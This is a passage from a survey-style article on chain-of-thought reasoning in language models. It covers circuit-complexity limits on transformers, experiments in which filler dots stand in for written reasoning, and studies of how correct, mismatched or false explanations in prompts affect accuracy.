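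- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve however long the input is. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length n, for example as n³. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether a majority of their inputs are true.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow in proportion to log n, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in polynomial time.

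Leaving aside some technicalities, each class contains the one before it. TC⁰ is small but includes some useful problems, such as multiplying long numbers. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass, assuming its arithmetic precision grows no faster than log n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve changes with the number of intermediate tokens.

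| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, with no known example where the extra tokens help |
| About n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

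They prove the last result by making a transformer imitate a *Turing machine*, a textbook model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each intermediate token records one step of the machine: its new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no separate store for the tape, so it has to work out what the current cell contains from this record. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, the transformer adds up the earlier movements to find the machine's position, then looks up what the machine last wrote there. The proof assumes a somewhat idealized transformer, for example one that divides its attention equally among the tokens it selects. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable in practice.

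Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in a different way in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They assume that the model rounds every number to a fixed number of digits, as real models do. Without intermediate tokens, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates and is strictly smaller. With T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

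In both results, the two accounts of why explanations help partly overlap. The extra tokens do add computation, but that computation is sequential only because the tokens' content depends on what the model has already worked out.

### Five objects and a long list of swaps

The standard example is a shuffling puzzle. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) uses a version with five objects in slots A to E and a list of swaps, and the model has to find where everything ends up. A chain of thought for four swaps could look like this:

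| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | apple | book | coin | die | egg |
| Swap A and B | book | apple | coin | die | egg |
| Swap B and C | book | coin | apple | die | egg |
| Swap A and D | die | coin | apple | book | egg |
| Swap C and E | die | coin | egg | book | apple |

Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap. If a model writes out the rows, one or two layers are enough, as *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes.

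A model that can't write out the rows could combine the swaps in pairs instead of going through them one at a time, since two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement. It could then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds this way, and doubling its length adds one more. But because the number of rounds grows with the list, a long enough list will need more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out. Circuits of fixed depth can use a cleverer method for four objects, but nobody knows of one that works for five.

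Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this kind of puzzle and on three other tasks. One, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to do in parallel. Researchers believe the other two, repeated squaring and working out the output of a circuit, are also inherently sequential. On the sequential tasks, models that used a chain of thought succeeded once they had more than a few layers, while models without one needed many layers or failed altogether.

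### The conjecture behind the argument

The claim that one pass cannot solve the five-object puzzle for lists of every length depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The puzzle is *complete* for NC¹, meaning that a TC⁰ method for it would yield one for every other problem in NC¹. If the two classes are equal, a one-pass solution might exist.

Most specialists believe the conjecture, but such beliefs became less secure in 2026. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes an argument that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed in an OpenAI preprint. By their analysis, it shows that detecting duplicates in a list takes more gates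 than any fixed multiple of the list's length. If the argument holds up, this will be the first such bound for general circuits. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) builds on another OpenAI result, about AC⁰. None of this work settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹, and as of early December 2026 the conjecture has been neither proved nor refuted.

For the model that Li and colleagues analyze, the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Their one-pass transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, and mathematicians proved long ago that the five-object puzzle is not in AC⁰.

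### What some transformer can do, and what a trained one does

The positive theorems are existence proofs, which show that some setting of a transformer's parameters would carry out a given procedure, but not that training will find it. Giving GPT-3 room for a polynomial number of tokens does not by itself make it a reliable theorem prover. The theorems also don't establish that a trained model uses its chain of thought as the transformer in the proof does, with each token recording a result that the next step needs.

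The negative results are different, because a limit on all transformers also applies to trained ones. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define a task's *ceiling*, the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it, averaged over inputs. Suppose someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that a shallow computation could produce without reading the chain, such as dots or a copy of the question. The model then has only a fixed number of passes to reach its answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

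The theorem is informative only where the ceiling is low. There are 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and He and colleagues put the ceiling for these at chance, about 1.7%. (For models with logarithmic precision, this again assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.) They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, to combine lists of 8 to 128 such rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after every item were right at every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Models without a chain did well on short lists and collapsed on longer ones, though those with more layers could handle longer lists before collapsing.

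These limits all describe what happens as inputs get longer while the network stays the same, so they do not fix the length at which a particular model fails. With the pairing method, 60 layers might in principle be enough for lists longer than any real prompt, if training had taught the model to use it. Many everyday problems, including most of GSM8K, take only a few steps. The theorems allow a model to solve those without writing any words first, and only experiments can show whether it does.

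### Dots in place of words

Experiments in 2023 suggested that the wording helped, rather than the extra computation. Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots and found no benefit from the dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that on common question-answering and mathematics tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

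Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers were incapable of using dots or had just never learned to. They trained a small model (four layers, 34 million parameters) on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model must decide whether any three groups of digits in a list add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three groups give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

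Pfau and colleagues chose this puzzle because its parts can be solved independently. A chain of thought can list the sum of every pair and check each sum against the remaining items. Each dot could in principle handle one pair instead, with the final token checking whether any of them found a match. Adding even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰, since the equivalent circuit gets larger but no deeper. They argue that the dots nonetheless let it solve more of the problems within TC⁰.

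The model learned to do this. On lists of twelve items, it scored 100% with dots, while models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. To check that the dots contributed, the researchers froze most of the network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots.

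Learning to use the dots was hard, however. When the training data contained only dots, the model stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen, the same as with no dots. It also had to be trained on written chains for the same kind of puzzle, with steps that could be worked out in parallel. When the researchers used chains whose later steps depended on earlier ones, eight of nine training runs showed no benefit from filler. Most human reasoning in a model's training data looks more like these serial chains, which may be why the early commercial models gained nothing from filler.

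In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that newer models do benefit from filler, without special training. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, adding filler before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem also helped. The effect could be larger in his later tests, which used questions that link several facts in a row. Counting to 300 nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions, from 18% to 34%, as Brauer, Verdun and Marks note in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

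Brauer and colleagues then tested models with public weights, whose internal states they could examine. Each prompt had five solved examples with filler, followed by a question, the filler, and a place for the answer. The table gives accuracy without and with filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
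| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2·bec − 21; what is 2·cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations also included irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2's set was easier. Other models gained less. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition.

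Two details of these experiments help separate computation from wording. Filler placed *before* the question didn't help. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so it can't use those dots to work on the question, even though they make the prompt just as long. The choice of filler also mattered a little. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters did roughly ten points worse on one-fact addition. Brauer and colleagues think any sequence works as long as it doesn't disrupt the model.

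A model can also write the filler itself. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, did so in 71% of attempts when the prompt included examples and an instruction not to reason in words. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with counting.

### Reading the numbers behind the dots

If the model is computing something over the dots, its states there should contain intermediate results. In the equations example, the model has to get from 50 to 100, then 79, 158 and 129. Brauer and colleagues looked for such values with a method called the *logit lens*. A model normally converts only its last layer's state into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to states from earlier layers, to see which tokens already get high probability.

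They subtracted what was common to all problems, then added up the results over the filler positions and the upper half of the network. For equations that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the intermediate value (79 in the example) was among the top two numbers 82% of the time and among the top five 95% of the time. When they scored each problem against another problem's readout, the value was among the top five 1.3% of the time, so the method wasn't just picking out numbers common in such tasks.

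The readings also suggest why the model fails. In one test of two-fact addition with ten dots, the correct sum was among the top two numbers in 22% of the problems DeepSeek V3 got right and 2% of those it got wrong. The two facts were, if anything, easier to read in the problems it got wrong. When it failed, the model had usually found both atomic numbers but not added them.

A value can be present without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also intervened. A transformer stores some numbers for each token it has processed and reads them when it processes later tokens, instead of processing the earlier text again. They ran the model on two problems, a donor and a target, and copied the donor's stored numbers into the target at the filler positions only, leaving the target's question in place. If the answer depends on what the model computed over the dots, it should shift toward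 the donor's answer.

The equation test used 409 pairs of problems with different middle values but the same final arithmetic. The transplant changed the target's answer in 34.7% of cases, and the model gave exactly the donor's answer in 6.4%. On one-fact addition, the model gave exactly the donor's answer in 13% of cases. That rate was 22% when the model had originally been right about the donor and wrong about the target.

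These low rates would be weak evidence on their own, because any damage to the stored numbers could change an answer. The donor's answer also became much more likely even when the model didn't output it, which is better evidence. On the equations, it typically moved from 236th to 15th place among the possible next tokens. With 50 dots on two-fact addition, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the full effect, while copying the other 41 had little effect. So the filler positions contribute specific values to the answer. But in about two-thirds of the equation problems, the transplant didn't change the answer, perhaps because the model could still work it out from the question.

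### How filler compares with a written chain

On puzzles that split into independent parts, filler dots can help a model nearly as much as written reasoning. Pfau and colleagues' small models reached 100% on 3SUM with either. On a second puzzle, which involved counting pairs after undoing a scrambling rule, the best runs scored 78.7% with an immediate answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written chain. Filler provided about nine-tenths of the written chain's improvement over an immediate answer, but only after the model had trained on written chains. But on the even rearrangements of five objects, He and colleagues found 100% accuracy with the chain and chance accuracy once they erased it.

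The comparison is less direct for large models that weren't trained to use filler. Brauer and colleagues compared filler with written reasoning on the equations by looking at the model's internal states, not its accuracy. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared in its states just before the model wrote it down. When the model was given dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order as when it answered immediately, from lower to higher layers, but were spread across more positions. This looks like an ordinary single pass with more room, as the theory predicts for filler. It is a visual comparison on one task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that the two methods are different algorithms. An accuracy of 61% still leaves many failures on problems made of four small arithmetic steps, and written working would probably do considerably better.

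In experiments by He and colleagues, erasing the chain lowered open reasoning models' scores by between 52 and 82 percentage points on AIME and a 500-problem subset of MATH. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score by six points on Greenblatt's competition problems. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, and the loss from erasing probably overstates the need for words, since these models learned to answer only after a long chain. Still, extra room for parallel computation seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of what written reasoning adds on harder mathematics problems.

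Removing a model's chain hurts accuracy partly because it removes the finished answer. Accuracy held up when He and colleagues shuffled the chain's sentences, which leaves a line such as "so the answer is 4" intact, but shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as deleting the whole chain. When they kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. These results fit their theorem that the answer must be readable from the question and the finished chain in a single pass. The earlier lines still matter, because on a sequential problem the model needed them to reach the answer.

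The evidence therefore suggests that extra computation provides a real but modest part of the benefit, at least for recent large models on short problems. On long sequential problems, the model needs the content of the tokens, but the theorems do not require that content to be readable to people. A model could record the arrangement of the five objects as a row of words or as a single number from 1 to 120. Either would work equally well for the next step, but a person would need a key to understand the number.

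## Do worked explanations in the prompt help, and must they be correct?

Explanations inside demonstrations could help by teaching the model a method, or just by getting it to write out its working before it answers. Putting false steps in the explanations helps distinguish these possibilities. The false steps should lower accuracy if the model is learning the method, and make little difference if it is only learning to write out its working.

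### Early results were uneven

In *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues added explanations to demonstrations for 40 difficult tasks and compared these explanations with matched controls, such as the same explanation with its words scrambled or an explanation from another demonstration. The largest model gained more from the real explanations than from the controls, so neither a longer prompt nor relevant vocabulary could account for the whole gain. Smaller models didn't benefit. The explanations came after the answers, so any gain had to come from the demonstrations.

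Ye and Durrett got weaker results the same year. Their three tasks were their puzzles about who knows whom, an adversarial version of HotpotQA, and e-SNLI. In the HotpotQA task, a question needs facts from two paragraphs, and the passage also contains misleading paragraphs. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives accuracy without explanations, then with explanations placed before the answers. OPT is a Meta model, and the other three belong to the GPT-3 family.

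| Model | Puzzles | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5% → 29.6% | 49.7% → 52.6% | 44.0% → 39.3% |
| GPT-3 | 49.5% → 47.1% | 49.1% → 54.1% | 43.3% → 40.4% |
| InstructGPT | 54.8% → 58.5% | 53.2% → 58.2% | 56.8% → 41.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0% → 86.9% | 77.7% → 82.4% | 69.1% → 75.6% |

Only text-davinci-002 gained from explanations on every task. InstructGPT lost 15 points on e-SNLI when it explained first but gained 2.6 when it explained after answering. Ye and Durrett think the task matters, because the large gains in earlier work came from program-like problems such as arithmetic, while their own tasks involve reasoning about a text.

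Accurate explanations in the demonstrations also didn't guarantee accurate ones from the model. In one HotpotQA passage, the figure was 24 for one manga and 64 for another, but InstructGPT's explanation gave 64 for the first. In another case, it gave one man's birth year as 1835 and another's as 1808, then identified the first man as older. On the puzzles, where a program could check every explanation, 72.8% of InstructGPT's explanations and 91.6% of text-davinci-002's agreed with the passage.

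### Explanations built from keywords

Writing explanations by hand for every new task is slow. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, automated it with a method called AMPLIFY, which has four steps:

1. **Choose a small helper model.** They used GPT-2 and BERT, which have a little over 100 million parameters each.
2. **Choose the demonstrations.** The program collects questions that the large model got wrong. It ranks them by the helper's probability for the wrong label minus its probability for the right one, and takes those with the largest difference.
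3. **Find the influential words.** For each chosen question, the program calculates how sensitive the helper's score for the right label is to each word, and keeps the top five. This is called *feature attribution*.
4. **Write the explanation.** A template turns the five words into a sentence saying that they are important clues to the correct answer. The sentence goes between the question and the answer in the demonstration.

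The helper is there for step 3, which usually relies on gradients. These measure how much an output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. Calculating them requires access to a model's internals, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-3, and takes a lot of computation for a model that large.

On seven tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 60.8% when the demonstrations had only answers, 62.9% with human-written chains of thought, and 72.7% with AMPLIFY. The keywords may account for little of AMPLIFY's gain, though. When Krishna and colleagues kept the keyword explanations but picked the demonstrations at random, the average fell to 62.0%. Some of the tests were also small. On Snarks, a sarcasm-detection task, AMPLIFY raised GPT-3.5 from 75.0% to 91.6%. All the published Snarks scores are multiples of 1/36, so the test set probably had 36 questions, which would make the gain six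 questions.

*Self-AMPLIFY* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2024) removes the helper by using models of at most 7 billion parameters, which are small enough to run attribution methods on directly. It selects questions for demonstrations based on whether the model itself answers them correctly. The explanations come from applying attribution to the same model, asking it to list the important words, or asking it to justify the correct answer in a few steps.

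The step-by-step justifications did best. Across five benchmarks and both ways of choosing demonstrations, Mistral-7B averaged 53.5% with answers only, 61.1% with keywords from attribution and 65.4% with steps it wrote itself. These were single runs. The much smaller Gemma-2B barely improved.

Bhan and colleagues also replaced the keywords with random words from the question, and ran this test ten times. Mistral-7B averaged 54.6% with random words and scored between 57.5% and 57.7% with keywords chosen by the three methods, so choosing the right words added about three points.

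In their rerun of the original AMPLIFY, the BERT helper scored 20.9% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options gets 20%. Its keywords still raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, another open model, from 53.3% to 61.3% with one set of demonstrations and from 56.3% to 68.0% with the other. Mistral-7B gained nothing with the first set and three points with the second. A helper that scores near chance is unlikely to identify the words that matter, so something else probably helped Zephyr, perhaps the act of picking out words from the question before answering.

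### Human, self-written and external explanations

The broadest recent comparison is by Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on six benchmarks. Each prompt had six demonstrations, drawn from questions that the model had got wrong without any. The explanations came from three sources:

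- People had written explanations for two of the benchmarks, e-SNLI and ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA.
- The model under test wrote its own, in three steps, after being told the correct answer.
- An external model, either GPT-4o-mini or OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote a concise explanation from the question and the correct answer.

The table gives average accuracy over the four models, with demonstrations chosen at random from the questions each model had missed. The second column gives accuracy with no demonstrations, only the instruction to think step by step. In the Boolean expressions task, the model works out whether an expression such as "not ( True ) and ( True )" is true. In the causal judgment task, it predicts what a typical person would say caused an event.

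| Benchmark | Demonstrations without explanations | Step by step | Self-written | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1% | 75.6% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 59.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Snarks | 58.7% | 75.2% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1% | 80.6% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causal judgment | 61.9% | 64.8% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% |
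| GSM8K | 72.4% | 80.9% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help, and that external ones are the most reliable. Both claims fit the table, but nearly all the large gains are on Boolean expressions and Snarks. On ECQA, the best explanations added less than a point, and the human ones lowered accuracy slightly. On GSM8K, the plain instruction beat every kind of demonstration with explanations.

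The effect of explanations also differed widely between models. o3-mini's explanations lowered the e-SNLI average by nearly 12 points, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-8B improved with them. The drop came from Mistral-7B, which fell from 67.9% to 47.2%, and Llama-70B, which fell from 73.5% to 43.5%. Llama-70B's results also varied a lot between runs.

One likely reason is how Dhaini and colleagues requested these explanations. For e-SNLI, they told the external models to write one sentence connecting the two statements, without hinting at the label. In one example, the statements were "A man dressed for cooler weather blows leaves" and "A man for cooler weather", and the correct label was neutral. o3-mini wrote that the second statement highlights an aspect described in more detail in the first, which gives little reason to choose "neutral". The human explanation, that the two descriptions of the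 man mean the same thing, was worse because it would support a different label.

### Explained demonstrations also made the models write

The prompts with explanations also included an instruction to write one, and their demonstrations put the explanation before the answer. In eight of the nine outputs shown in the appendix, all from runs with mismatched explanations, the model explains first and then answers. Any gain from adding explanations could therefore come from the explanations in the demonstrations or from the model's own reasoning.

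Another problem with the self-written condition is that its instruction asked for the answer before the explanation, while its demonstrations gave the explanation first. One printed output follows the demonstrations, and another follows the instruction. A model that answers first can't use its explanation to reach the answer, so this conflict may partly explain why self-written explanations did worse.

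The GSM8K comparison is uncertain for a different reason. GPT-4o-mini scored 36.5% with no demonstrations and 89.9% with demonstrations that supposedly had no explanations. Such a jump is hard to believe if the model was still answering without writing out any working. GSM8K's reference answers include worked solutions, so the demonstrations may have contained them, or the model may have written out some working unprompted. Dhaini and colleagues don't print this prompt.

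Their tests with mismatched explanations help separate the two causes. They kept the questions and answers in the demonstrations but swapped in explanations from a different benchmark, for example pairing Boolean expressions with explanations of sarcastic remarks. The demonstrations still placed an explanation before each answer, but the explanations contained nothing about Boolean logic.

The next table compares three versions of the same demonstrations. The ranges cover the two external explainers. The last column is approximate because its scores are those in the previous column minus the average drop that Dhaini and colleagues report.

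| Benchmark | No explanations | Matching explanations | Explanations from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 80.4% | 76.2–77.0% | 68–69% |
| e-SNLI | 73.7% | 72.1–74.3% | 61–63% |
| Snarks | 61.4% | 79.2–81.6% | 69–72% |
| Boolean expressions | 73.2% | 91.0–92.6% | 82–84% |
| Causal judgment | 62.6% | 62.6–63.4% | 60–61% |
| GSM8K | 76.5% | 70.4–70.6% | about 67% |

On Snarks and Boolean expressions, explanations on the wrong subject were still much better than none, giving about half the gain of matching ones. Telling the model to think step by step also beat demonstrations without explanations by the most on these two benchmarks. So about half the benefit there probably came from getting the model to write before it answered. On the other four benchmarks, matching explanations added little or did harm, and mismatched ones did more harm.

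The other half of the gain does seem to depend on content. On Boolean expressions, with randomly chosen demonstrations, Mistral-7B scored 59.0% without explanations, 44.9% when told to think step by step, and 80.0% with o3-mini's explanations. Writing out steps by itself didn't help, and the model apparently needed to be shown how to work through an expression.

Dhaini and colleagues also shuffled explanations among questions from the same benchmark. This lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points for self-written explanations, 5.2 for human ones, 10.2 for GPT-4o-mini's and 6.4 for o3-mini's. The results varied a lot. Shuffled self-written explanations raised accuracy on Snarks by 6.3 points, while shuffling GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered accuracy on Boolean expressions by 18.1 points and removed nearly all of their benefit. In that task, a shuffled explanation can contradict the answer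 beside it. In one printed prompt, the explanation concludes that an expression is true, but the answer is given as "false".

### Choosing explanations by measured faithfulness

Explanations may be more useful when they reflect how the model reached its answer. To test this, Dhaini and colleagues scored the model's own explanations with two existing measures of faithfulness and used the scores to choose demonstrations.

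The first measure averages three checks. One prompts the model to judge whether the explanation can answer questions generated from it. Another rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and tests whether the model changes its answer. The last deletes the words the model named as important and tests whether the model detects that it no longer has enough information. An explanation counts as faithful if its average is in the top quarter for that benchmark. The second measure makes the smallest edit that would support a different answer, and counts the explanation as faithful if the model switches to that answer.

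The two measures disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations, about as often as if each had labeled them by coin toss. The cut-off may partly explain this. The first measure was supposed to label only the top quarter faithful, but on GSM8K it labeled at least 63% of Mistral-7B's explanations faithful, presumably because many scores were tied.

Selecting the explanations rated most faithful raised average accuracy by about one point over random selection with either measure. Selecting those rated least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points with the first measure and 4.1 with the second. But the second measure's loss came from GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 69.0% to 30.7%. On the other five benchmarks, the explanations it rated least faithful gave the best average accuracy, at 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for those it rated most faithful and 70.9% for random ones. At best, these measures are a weak guide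 to which explanations will help.

### Demonstrations with false reasoning

A mismatched explanation can be true but irrelevant, while other experiments make the reasoning itself wrong. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), Wang, Min and colleagues wrote demonstrations with invalid steps, and models kept most of the accuracy they had with valid ones. Keeping the steps relevant to the question and in a sensible order mattered much more than their validity. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues found a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023).

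These prompts contained only a few demonstrations. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, increased the number to 40. In one version they corrupted the reasoning but left the final answers correct. For GSM8K they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, and for questions about calendar dates they shifted the dates by 30 days. In the other they kept the reasoning and changed the answers.

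Corruption of either kind made little difference with four or five examples, but with 40 it cut accuracy roughly in half on GSM8K and the date questions. Yang and colleagues think a model relies mostly on what it learned in training when the prompt has few examples, and follows the examples more as their number grows.

The pattern was different on a task in which the model is told who flipped a coin and who didn't, and must say whether it is still heads up. Even 40 demonstrations with false reasoning did little harm, as long as the answers were correct. When the answers were wrong, accuracy fell faster than on the other tasks. With only two possible answers, a wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one, and the model learned to give the opposite.

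In their ablations, Dhaini and colleagues compared the model's original explanations of its wrong answers, which they had tried first, with the explanations of the correct answer that they settled on. Switching to explanations of the correct answer raised accuracy by 17.7 points on Boolean expressions and 6.7 on e-SNLI, made no difference on Snarks, and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on ECQA.

### False steps in an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic

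A few false steps can do great damage when the task is unfamiliar. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, gave GPT-3.5 three demonstrations of addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. (They are a different group from the one that proposed least-to-most prompting.)

One demonstration adds 86 and 57 in base 9. In decimal, 6 + 7 is 13, which is one nine and 4 left over, so the last digit is 4 with 1 to carry. Then 8 + 5 + 1 is 14, which is one nine and 5 left over, so the answer is 154. Zhou and colleagues kept these steps and the answer but inserted extra steps that the later ones don't use. An inserted step might be irrelevant, such as a statement that there are five oceans on Earth, or false, such as "5 + 9 = 14", which makes no sense in base 9 because there is no digit 9.

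They did the same for base 11, for the SCAN commands described earlier, and for questions about family relationships, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over small, medium and large numbers of inserted steps. In the "shuffled" column, the explanations are clean but attached to the wrong demonstrations.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Shuffled | Irrelevant steps | False steps |
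|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| SCAN, commands of equal length | 8.8% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| SCAN, longer commands | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Family relationships | 40.0% | 45.7% | 39.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

On base-9 addition, false steps removed most of the benefit of demonstrations, and shuffling the explanations removed much less. A shuffled explanation still shows correct base-9 addition on different numbers, so the model can still learn the method from it, which is harder when a step is false.

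Adding demonstrations lowered accuracy when their explanations contained enough false steps. With clean explanations, accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 24.8% with one demonstration to 50.5% with five. With about two false steps per explanation, it still rose, from 17.5% to 25.6%. With about six, it fell from 11.3% to 5.7%, which is lower than with no demonstrations.

False steps also lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, Google's Gemini-Pro. It scored 88.0% on base-9 addition with clean explanations and 66.8 points lower when the explanations contained a medium number of false steps.

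Zhou and colleagues repaired most of the damage using a single clean demonstration. They had GPT-3.5 compare each corrupted explanation with the clean one and rewrite it, discarded any rewrite that no longer reached the right answer, and then took a vote among several attempts at the test question. On base-9 addition, when the explanations contained false steps, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 53.7%. Voting alone raised it only to 18.5%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting.

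### How wrong explanations can work while irrelevant ones hurt

These results can be reconciled, because a model can learn the format and topic of an explanation from a demonstration without learning its logic. When Yang and colleagues swap plus and minus in a word problem, the text is still a series of short calculations about the quantities in the question, followed by an answer. A model that can already solve such problems can copy the form and supply the right operations itself.

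In another experiment that supports this, they gave models demonstrations from other tasks, such as sports or coin flips, and then asked GSM8K questions. The models copied the style of the demonstrations, including connecting words such as "so" and "therefore", but still did arithmetic about the question they were asked. Some of these mismatched prompts did nearly as well as demonstrations from GSM8K, and much better than the instruction to think step by step. However, each explanation in those demonstrations still matched its own question.

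In the mismatched prompts of Dhaini and colleagues, the explanations had nothing to do with the questions, and a model could learn to write unrelated explanations too. Llama-70B did this in one printed case. The question was what sanctions against a school had seemed to do to the school's efforts to change, and the correct answer was "ignore". All six demonstrations had explanations taken from e-SNLI, about people on benches and men playing soccer. The model wrote that a woman was probably traveling because she was checking baggage, and chose the wrong answer. Even if every step in the borrowed explanations were true, the model would still have learned from them to write about something other than the question. With the same demonstrations, Llama-70B correctly answered an easy question about slow cooking on a grill.

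Base-9 addition is different because the model needs to get the logic from the demonstrations too. GPT-3.5 got only 7.2% right without demonstrations, so it had little knowledge to fall back on when the explanations were wrong. That would explain why three demonstrations with false steps did so much harm there, while four or five such demonstrations did almost no harm to models solving ordinary word problems.

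Not every result fits this pattern. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 did nearly as badly on the equal-length SCAN commands, scoring 8.8%, but false steps lowered its score on that task by less than seven points. It did much better on family relationships, also without demonstrations, scoring 40.0%, yet with false steps it scored well below that. How easily a model can recognize and skip a false step probably matters too, but none of these experiments measures that separately.

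### Training on corrupted explanations

Training can make the logic of an explanation matter even less. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search algorithm's steps, and the solution. When they replaced each record with one from an unrelated maze, the resulting models solved about as many mazes, and solved more in some tests on unfamiliar types of maze.

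These models had no earlier knowledge of mazes, so pretraining can't explain the result. But they trained on a very large number of mazes paired with correct solutions, and could have learned the task from those pairs alone. A model can't learn base-9 addition this way from three demonstrations, because many rules would fit three answers.

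## Does the answer change when the explanation is changed?

Experiments with corrupted demonstrations show what a model learns from explanations of other problems. To find out whether a model uses its explanation of the current question, researchers have to edit that explanation. They keep the question x fixed, replace the explanation e with an altered version e′, and compare the answer distributions p(y | x, e) and p(y | x, e′).

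The question has to stay the same when the explanation is edited. A new question would change both the explanation and the answer, so nobody could tell whether the answer changed because of the explanation or directly because of the question. If the answer changes with the explanation, it must depend on it, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose the explanation for the juggler question is edited to give 10 golf balls and the model still answers 4. The model may have ignored the explanation, or it may have checked the 10 against the question and corrected it.

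### Measuring the two routes

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) used causal mediation analysis to measure both routes from question to answer. This statistical method separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't.

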